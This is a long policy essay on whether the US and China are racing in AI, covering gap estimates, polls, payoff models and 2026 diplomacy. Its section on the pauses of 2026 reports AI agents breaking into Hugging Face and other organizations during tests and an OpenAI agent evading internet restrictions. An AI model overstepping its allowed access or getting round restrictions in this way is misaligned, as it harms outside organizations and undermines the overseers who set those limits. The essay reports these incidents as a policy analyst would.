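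His last point is stronger because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. A dangerous American system can harm Americans even if China is years behind. But the rapid spread of AI he describes is also a problem for regulation, because one country's rules won't keep out the same capability in a model published elsewhere.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a cybersecurity test. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company said it would pause all other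 training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

These incidents count against the claim that falling behind China is the main danger. Both companies were among the world's leaders in AI, and their own systems caused the harm. The pauses showed that a leading company can slow down without a law or a treaty. NASA stopped flying crews after the Apollo 1 fire and still reached the Moon first. Neither case proves that a competitor can stop without losing much ground. The Soviet Moon rocket was in serious trouble, which NASA could not count on, and the AI companies paused only briefly, on terms they set themselves.

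Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concluded that the industry should pace its development of new models. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed him, while Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such concerns. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Even if that is true, it does not reduce the risks of speed, and an official who weighs only the risk of not being first will always find a reason to go faster.

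The administration did accept some oversight. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord, promising to work with independent auditors and prevent their systems from hacking others. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses these deadlines would not be breaking the law.

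## Is there a US-China AI race, and who is ahead?

When Jay Clayton said that the risk of not being first was high, he assumed that somebody else was trying to be first. Chinese and American companies do compete for customers, engineers and test scores. But people who warn about losing the AI race usually think China is trying to beat the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at nearly every intellectual task, or to the superintelligence that might follow.

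### The case that China is racing

Some Chinese founders do say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has told Chinese interviewers that AGI is the company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step toward superintelligence. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who wrote of a "cruel arms race", evidently believes he is taking part in one.

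Chinese companies also build models that fit these ambitions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calls it by far the largest open-weight model, almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. A company that only wanted cheap, useful software would have less reason to build a model this large.

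China's armed forces are interested too. Semafor's *China wins with US playbook* reports that within months of R1's success, the state arms maker Norinco had put a DeepSeek-powered system into an autonomous combat vehicle. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based planner could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours.

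Beijing does not want to slow down either. After Dario Amodei called on American companies to pace their work, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

All this is good evidence of ambition but weak evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. Founders everywhere use grand goals to attract engineers and investors. An army can put today's models into its vehicles without expecting later AI to give it a decisive advantage, and a country that is behind would refuse to slow down even if the competition were only commercial.

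### The case that it is not

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. He argues that Beijing's policies do not show the drive for superintelligence that American officials and executives attribute to it, and that acting on this belief makes everyone less safe.

The targets of China's AI Plus program support his view, since they concern how many people and businesses use AI. According to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site relaying a *Foreign Policy* article from autumn 2026, the Chinese government announced plans in January for 1,000 industrial AI agents and 1,000 demonstration companies by 2027. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, thinks Beijing has recognized that the country with the strongest model may not be the dominant AI power. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different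 AI races*, compares the American effort to a series of sprints and the Chinese one to a marathon.

But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different direction partly to constraints on its industry. A government that cannot get enough advanced chips has good reason to praise uses that need fewer of them, and China might change its priorities if it could get more. The industry is also short of money. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

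Published plans also cannot rule out a secret project, but one would need enormous data centers and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide from satellites. CIA analysts reasoned similarly about Soviet missile bases in 1960.

The evidence fits a Chinese government that wants AI used throughout its economy and Chinese companies that want to build AGI. That is enough for serious competition. The government could still decide to back those companies with a crash program, but there is no good evidence that it has.

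### Who promoted the race story

Since 2017, American companies have promoted the idea of an AI race with China. Transformer traces their campaign, drawing on a forthcoming paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. After China published its AI plan that year, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* describing a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

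Companies that sell AI to the military had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Investors could profit too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China. Shortly afterward he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. The fund reportedly now manages more than $1.5 billion.

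Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is a good explanation of why people might promote the story of an AI race with China. But the Pentagon had other reasons to buy AI, so its contracts may not have depended on that story, and Transformer grants that some people who promote it are sincere. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes too far when it calls the threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation".

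An interested party may still be right, as Wernher von Braun was about Soviet rockets in 1961, or badly wrong, as the Air Force was about Soviet missiles. The AI companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, Anthropic wants to stop the sales, and each can present its policy as the way to win the race.

### How a false belief can start a race

A mistaken belief in a race can become true if both sides act on it. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is *p*, its average results are:

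- holding back: 4(1 − *p*)
- racing: 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*

Racing becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. Two governments that would both prefer restraint will therefore race if each is fairly sure the other has started. Each will then see the other's new data centers as proof that it was right, which is similar to the loop Liu and Widder describe.

The result changes if racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, say 5 instead of 3. Each government then does better by racing, whatever it believes about the other. People who expect the first superintelligence to give its owner lasting dominance see the contest this way. Transformer reports that this idea became popular among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT. Better information about China's intentions would not reassure them, because they think the prospect of dominance will eventually lead China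 to race. Much of the disagreement over whether there is a race is therefore about what the winner would get.

The atomic bomb shows the expense and danger of a mistaken race. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl note that most of the scientists who pushed for the Manhattan Project feared a German bomb, although Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to go ahead, given how little they knew. But the project consumed 0.4% of American output in 1944, and spies stole secrets from it that helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

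### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research organization, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. Stanford's 2026 AI Index seems to disagree with both. It concludes that the gap "has effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).

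Epoch's index combines many tests. A statistical model estimates how hard each test is and how well it separates strong AI models from weak ones, then gives each AI model the ability score that best predicts its results. A Chinese model's delay is the time since an American model first reached its score. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out on 1 December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen just short of that in March, with 144.0, and OpenAI's o3 had passed it in April, with 146.8, so V3.2 was about eight months behind.

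That calculation depends heavily on which dates are used. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. Counting from the announcement would put V3.2 more than eleven months behind, if the announced version was as good as the released one. The scores are also uncertain, and V3.2's margin of error (141.0 to 147.2) includes both of those American scores.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch's index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters stay private. They found an average delay of four months since January, up from three in a comparison the previous October. This delay doesn't measure how far China is behind, because companies in both countries release both kinds of model.

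AISI's estimate comes from its own tests of two Chinese open-weight models. The stronger was GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. On 70 short cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

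AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that Anthropic and OpenAI made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 and found it still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

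**Stanford's 2.7%** is a percentage difference, not a delay. Earlier editions took this comparison from Arena, a site where users choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A percentage difference between such ratings means little, because the scale has no natural zero.

Kimi K3 gives a sense of the size. In The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it has a rating of 1,679 for building web pages, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5. That is a lead of 2.9%. Under the usual chess formula, a lead of 48 points means winning this often:

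1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−48/400)) ≈ 0.57

A lead of about 3% can mean that users prefer one model's answer 57 times out of 100. Two models can be that close on everyday requests and far apart on hard ones. Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%.

Kimi K3 also shows how much the choice of test can change an estimate. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. At about the same time, scaling01 calculated the gap in several ways:

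| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Epoch's index, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch's index, comparing the trend in each country | 6.1 months |
| Forecast of how long Chinese models will take to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 | 11 months |

The company Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its index's weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3. Epoch's index includes advanced mathematics, which does not suit it. The last row instead shows how long China will take to reach the present American level. If the leader has just made a large jump, that will be longer than the time since America was at China's present level. The last three rows are provisional because scaling01 estimated the Epoch scores of Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview.

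### What the missile gap teaches about these estimates

Belfield and Ruhl warned in 2022 that talk of an "AI gap" with China could repeat the mistake of the missile gap. They thought the American lead in chips, research and talent was comfortable. That part of their case is now out of date, because Chinese models have come within months of the frontier and more of China's top researchers work in China. But their advice to find out what a rival really has before reacting is still sound.

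Outsiders can learn much more about Chinese AI than American analysts could about Soviet missiles. Moonshot published results from 35 tests, and its Kimi K3 model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Moonshot was selective, as Moscow had been in its launch announcements, and left out cyber tasks, long documents and serious mathematics. But within days, Epoch's first results showed that the model was weak in mathematics.

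Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an advance in AI and lead its rivals to pursue a capability that does not exist. Faking an advance would be difficult with a model anyone can download, but much easier with a military system such as the battlefield planner from Xi'an.

Both countries still hide things that could distort the estimates:

- *Unreleased models.* American companies often keep their best models private for months, so release dates make their lead look too small. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add two months to Epoch's average for this reason. The error could reverse if China becomes more secretive. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* cites reports that Beijing may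 restrict exports of its most advanced models, and foreigners would then be judging China by its second best.
- *Chip stocks.* The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Smuggled chips that the estimate missed would mean that China could do more than outsiders expect. They would also mean that its engineers get less out of each chip than they seem to. Hidden American chips would have the opposite effect, and test scores already leave out much of the American advantage, because they do not show how many copies of a model a country can run.
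- *Training costs.* Comparing the cost of a final training run, such as DeepSeek's, with an American company's whole research budget makes Chinese developers look far more efficient than they are. American companies seldom publish the cost of a single run, so outsiders cannot make a fair comparison.
- *Copying.* Distillation, or training on a rival's answers, makes a model's scores overstate what its developers could do alone. The White House has accused Moonshot of building on American intellectual property, as CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* recounts. American companies also learn from methods that Chinese developers publish, so the American lead is not wholly independent either.

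According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculated that the American advantage in computing should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that copying reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch measures. But little evidence supports dividing the 13 months this way, and the agreement could be partly luck.

If the estimate is roughly right, it weakens a common argument against slowing down. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". But Chinese developers who depend on new American models would have less to copy if those models came out later. ChinaTalk concludes that an American slowdown would probably shrink the lead but not eliminate it.

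In the missile gap, the main errors made the rival look stronger than it was. Several of the hidden factors in AI have the same effect, but secret chips and unreleased Chinese models could mean that China is stronger than it looks. The *Foreign Policy* article that Minval relays describes a more basic danger. In 1960 the American agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviets had, but they agreed that missiles were what to count. Washington now judges China by how well its models perform, while Beijing judges itself largely by how widely people use them. An accurate American estimate of the models could still miss how well China is doing by its own standard.

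## Is AI competition about prestige, power or everyday use?

A country can only be ahead in AI by some measure of what it wants from the technology. In 1961 Kennedy's advisers could say what they wanted from the Moon, which was prestige. Governments and companies give several reasons for building frontier AI, and the program differs from Apollo in most of the ways that matter to a race:

| Feature | Apollo | Frontier AI |
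|---|---|---|
| Finish line | A person on the Moon and safely back by the end of the decade | None that both sides accept |
| Foreign audience | More than 500 million people watched the landing | People abroad can use many of the models themselves |
| Direct economic return | Almost none for the government | Companies sell AI services, though they may not recover their costs |
| Military value | Little; officials recommended it for prestige | Cyberattack, intelligence and planning |
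| Who pays | American taxpayers | Mostly companies and investors, with more state money in China |
| After someone wins | Congress cut the budget and NASA canceled the last landings | Rivals catch up within months, and everyone starts on the next model |

The most important difference from the space race may be that AI competition has no agreed finish line. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that many experts expect AGI within a decade, while a few think it has already arrived. One country could therefore declare victory and the other could disagree, whereas nobody could have disputed who won the race to the Moon after Apollo 11.

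### Claiming the lead before the world

On 19 November 2026, Trump spoke in Shenzhen, China, to the leaders of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, at a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping. The audience included governments that both the United States and China want as customers. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him calling the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" and saying that Americans had invented it. He also credited investment in AI with driving American growth, according to ABC Color's *Trump dice que no va a consentir que la IA se regule* (2026).

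A claim like this is less convincing than a Moon landing because any leader can say that his country is first in AI. The White House now uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the boast did not refer to a particular achievement that listeners could check.

Xi has tried to win prestige by offering to share AI with other countries. The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, reports that he told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform. Open-weight models suit this approach because a poorer country can download one, adapt it and keep it. The approach also helps Chinese companies commercially by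 bringing them users.

The United States is courting some of the same countries. *川普APEC峰會演講 強調美續促亞太和平、繁榮 還談到管理「不好的因素」* (楊, 2026) describes an American program to export AI to Southeast Asia, including a $37 million contract between the Philippine defense department and an American company. The information comes secondhand from the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to Beijing.

### Who people think is ahead

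Two polls from June 2026 asked who leads. In the first, Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) asked Americans whether, "when it comes to developing artificial intelligence", the United States was more advanced, China was, or the two were about equal. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) gives the sample as 3,488 adults. The second poll, by the London consultancy Public First, covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Constantin (2026), in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, describes the question as being about "AI capability and innovation", and Wilkins, in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*, gives results for five countries:

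| Country and pollster | United States ahead | China ahead |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Pew) | 12% | 36% |
| United States (Public First) | 51% | 24% |
| Mexico (Public First) | 36% | 49% |
| Canada (Public First) | 27% | 40% |
| France (Public First) | 27% | 40% |
| Britain (Public First) | 26% | 44% |

China came first in 11 of Public First's 15 countries, all except the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. Constantin writes that a "clear majority" chose China in each of the 11, but in the four listed here it had less than half.

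The two American results are hard to reconcile. Pew's respondents could also say that the countries were about equal (18%) or that they were not sure (33%). Public First apparently offered no "equal" option, since its American figures add up to 100% with "don't know" as the only third answer. Leaving out that option would push some people toward each country, which could explain a higher American share but not why China's share was 24% in Public First's poll and 36% in Pew's. Differences in the wording, the samples or the earlier questions probably explain the rest, but they would have to be large to change which country came first.

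These surveys don't measure the technology itself, and by most estimates American models were still several months ahead. Someone who put China first may have been thinking of its robots, factories or cheap models, or of China's rise in general. *How Trump is making China great again* (Garton Ash, Krastev and Leonard, 2026) reports that many people around the world expect China to become even more powerful. The USIA had a similar problem in 1957, when its surveys could not separate the effect of Sputnik from that of Little Rock.

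Another Pew survey shows how much people's opinion of a country can affect whether they trust it on AI. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries. The median share who trusted China to regulate AI effectively was 43%, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. In Peru, 57% of people who liked China trusted it on AI, compared with 26% of those who disliked it. China ranked third in Pew's 2025 results, but those came from a different set of 25 countries, so the change does not show that opinion moved.

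Most Americans also want their own country to lead in AI, though some don't feel strongly about it. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 43% said leading was extremely or very important, and another 34% called it somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* has a more emphatic title but reports similar numbers, with 72% of 2,000 Americans rating the importance of leading at 6 or more out of 10. Neither question mentioned a price, unlike Gallup's 1961 question about the Moon, to which most people said no.

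### Whether AI has "firsts"

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was somewhat like a first in space. The rules were centuries old, the opponent was famous, and anyone watching could see who had won. Few AI records since then have been as clear.

In July 2025 two American companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced two days apart that their models had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. OpenAI announced first, but the contest's graders had marked only Google's solutions, so people could reasonably disagree about which company deserved the credit.

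A top score on a standard test is an even weaker first. There are dozens of tests, and a developer can advertise the ones that suit its model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A record may last only weeks, while Yuri Gagarin will always be the first person to have orbited the Earth. A proof of a famous unsolved problem is a stronger first, because mathematicians anywhere can check it and nobody else can be first to find it. But most people would never hear of it, and Kennedy made the same complaint about the Stanford particle accelerator.

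DeepSeek's R1 became famous once people could try it free on their phones, though it was not the first model of its kind. This suggests that price and access can impress a mass audience more than a technical record does. The Public First poll also suggests this, because people in most of the countries polled thought that China was ahead even though American companies held most of the records in June 2026.

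### The belief that the winner gains power

Some people in Washington and Silicon Valley consider prestige a minor issue, because whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, explain the argument. An AI as capable as human researchers could help design a better one, which would then design an even better one, and progress could speed up enormously. The leading country could also run many copies at once. It might learn to find its rival's missile submarines or build a defense that no missile could get through. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter the leading country, and a lead of a few months could become permanent.

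Trump sums this up as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Officials under President Biden felt a similar pressure, and privately judged every risk by whether it would keep China from getting there first, according to an Axios account quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Company leaders add a moral reason. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do.

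People who think AI competition is about power have reason to prefer the Manhattan Project to Apollo as a comparison, because a weapon, unlike a Moon landing, does not have to impress anyone to serve its purpose. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

The argument can fail at several points. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks a rival could protect its nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Spies could steal the advance. New weapons also take time to design, buy and manufacture, however clever the designer is. But a government may spend heavily to avoid permanent domination even if it thinks that outcome is unlikely. If it believes, even wrongly, that a rival will soon be able to disarm it, it may also be quicker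 to use force in a crisis.

In *人工智能大赌局*, the historian Harold James says that Trump and Xi have both confused the idea that AI can bring many useful benefits with the belief that controlling it brings almost absolute power. He accepts the first idea but objects to the second.

### Jeffrey Ding's case for everyday use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology changes the balance of power mainly as it spreads through a country's whole economy, which takes decades. In his view, the country that trains enough ordinary engineers to put the technology to use gains the most.

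Ding studies the industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead because it spread machine tools and standardized parts through many industries and trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because the United States spread computing more widely. On this view, Washington should worry less about which country has the best model and more about whether hospitals, factories and small firms can use a good one.

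Three revolutions are a small sample, and each country differed from its rivals in other ways. The more serious objection is that AI may not behave like earlier technologies. AI models already write much of the code that goes into their successors, whereas electric motors did not help design better motors. If that feedback becomes strong, the leader could pull away before slower adoption elsewhere has had time to matter, but if it stays weak, Ding's history is a better guide than the arms race. The two camps therefore disagree largely about how fast AI can improve itself, which nobody yet knows.

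### When each country would keep spending

A small example shows why it matters who is right. Two equally capable countries each decide, at the same time, whether to spend 30 on another round of development. Each cares only about its own average result and ignores money it has already spent.

Suppose two countries are racing to a goal, the only reward is prestige worth 100 to the winner, and competing costs each country 30. If both compete, each has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 50 − 30 = 20. Dropping out earns nothing, so both compete. A country that falls behind should quit once its chance of winning drops below 30%, because its expected reward is then less than the 30 it would spend. Once either country reaches the goal, the prize is gone and both should stop. The Moon race didn't follow this pattern exactly, since NASA's budget began to fall before the landing and the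 Soviet Union kept testing its Moon rocket until 1972.

With a useful technology, by contrast, a country has reason to keep spending even if it expects to come second. Suppose each round costs 30 and is worth 50 to any country that spends on it, plus 20 to the leader. A country that is certain to come second still gains 50 − 30 = 20, so it carries on. Taking the lead therefore doesn't end the competition, and spending stops only when another round brings in less than it costs.

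Now return to the prize of 100 and add a shared danger. Each country that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that costs both of them *D*, whoever caused it. One country's average results are then:

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| It races | 20 − 0.2*D* | 70 − 0.1*D* |
| It stops | −0.1*D* | 0 |

If *D* is 150, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries race and end up with −10 each. They would each have had 0 if both had stopped. If *D* is between 200 and 700, a country does better by doing the opposite of its rival. Both will stop regardless of what the other does only if *D* is above 700.

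Fear of domination makes stopping harder. Suppose that losing the race also lowers a country's payoff by 200, and *D* is 1,000. If the rival stops, racing alone yields −30, so stopping is better. But if the rival races, stopping yields −300 and racing yields −280. A country that expects its rival to race will then race too, even though the harm from an accident is large enough to have stopped a contest for prestige.

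A country gives up least by being cautious when most of the value comes from use. Suppose it can develop the useful technology slowly and safely, still get the 50 from use, and risk only the leader's bonus of 20. Going fast raises its chance of the bonus by 50 percentage points, which is worth 10. A loss of just over 100 from an accident is then enough to make both countries slow down, whatever each expects the other to do.

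Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach similar conclusions with a more detailed model. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. Pausing is easier for both countries if the winner gains a smaller advantage, or if it is uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence. When the countries are unequal, there is also a case in which one with a comfortable lead pauses and the other races to overtake it. The 15% comes from surveys of expert opinion, so it is an informed guess. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

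Other assumptions move the thresholds. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a winner who takes the whole market expects

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

where π is the chance that the AI does what its makers intended, *V* is the prize and *I* is the cost of building it. The winner collects nothing after a disaster. With that rule, the 700 in the example falls to 600. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out a weakness in its own model, which treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as a nuclear war or an AI takeover. Its authors think states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines, which makes racing somewhat more tempting when the risk of disaster is low.

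All these models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. In the United States, companies decide how fast to build, and a company bears only part of the damage from an accident that harms everyone. If it bears a tenth of *D*, it counts an accident that does 1,000 in damage to the country as 100, and it will keep racing long after the country would have stopped.

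## Could AI rivalry lead to an agreement like the Outer Space Treaty?

Two countries can keep racing even when both would be better off stopping, and an agreement is the obvious remedy. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, while both were still trying to reach the Moon. The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials also say the two presidents want people in charge of major military decisions, but by late November 2026 neither government had published a text committing it to this.

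### The talks from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. President Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to open talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

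On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. It also claimed the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's State Council confirmed the dialogue and the channel the next day but kept calling the subject AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Neither government accepted a limit on what it could build. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said AI must always stay under human control.

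Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

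Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being. VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster, found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks. According to Centrum.cz, China's foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control.

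Trump's position was unclear. In Shenzhen he told Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A day later he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". These statements are compatible if he objects to rules written by international bodies but not to a bargain between two presidents. The Outer Space Treaty began as something close to such a bargain, since the United States and the Soviet Union settled most of it before the General Assembly endorsed it.

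The Shenzhen understanding is much vaguer than the agreements that led to the Outer Space Treaty. In 1963 American officials also wanted to avoid a formal agreement, but they chose a United Nations resolution with a written text and argued beforehand about which weapons it would cover. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, nobody has explained what a "major" operation is or how either side would check on the other. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

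Later news has added little. On 3 December China's ambassador in Washington praised the Shenzhen meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, but he did not mention AI in the remarks in TASS's *Chinese diplomat hails trilateral summit as major step toward new model*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month.

### The conditions of 1967 applied to AI

Several circumstances made the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit easy to accept. Whether they hold for AI depends on what the agreement would forbid:

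| Rule | Is the forbidden thing of little use? | Could a rival see a serious breach? | Do both sides fear the same outcome? | Do few actors have the technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons in orbit (1967) | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| No nuclear launch decided by AI | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
| No major military operation without a person | No | No | Partly | No |
| A cap on training the most capable models | No | Sometimes | Disputed | Yes, but only for months |

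Countries gave up little by agreeing not to put nuclear bombs in orbit, because missiles in silos worked better. Automated weapons are attractive because they are fast, and requiring a person to approve attacks would slow them down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. A promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches is easier to make, though some countries would give up more than others. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think the idea might appeal to a weaker country that is losing ground.

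Verification is harder for AI than it was in space. The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit worked without inspection of satellites because American tracking could detect any breach large enough to matter. Satellite images can't show whether a person approved an attack. An army could also remove the need for human approval with a software update, or keep an officer at the controls who approves whatever the machine recommends.

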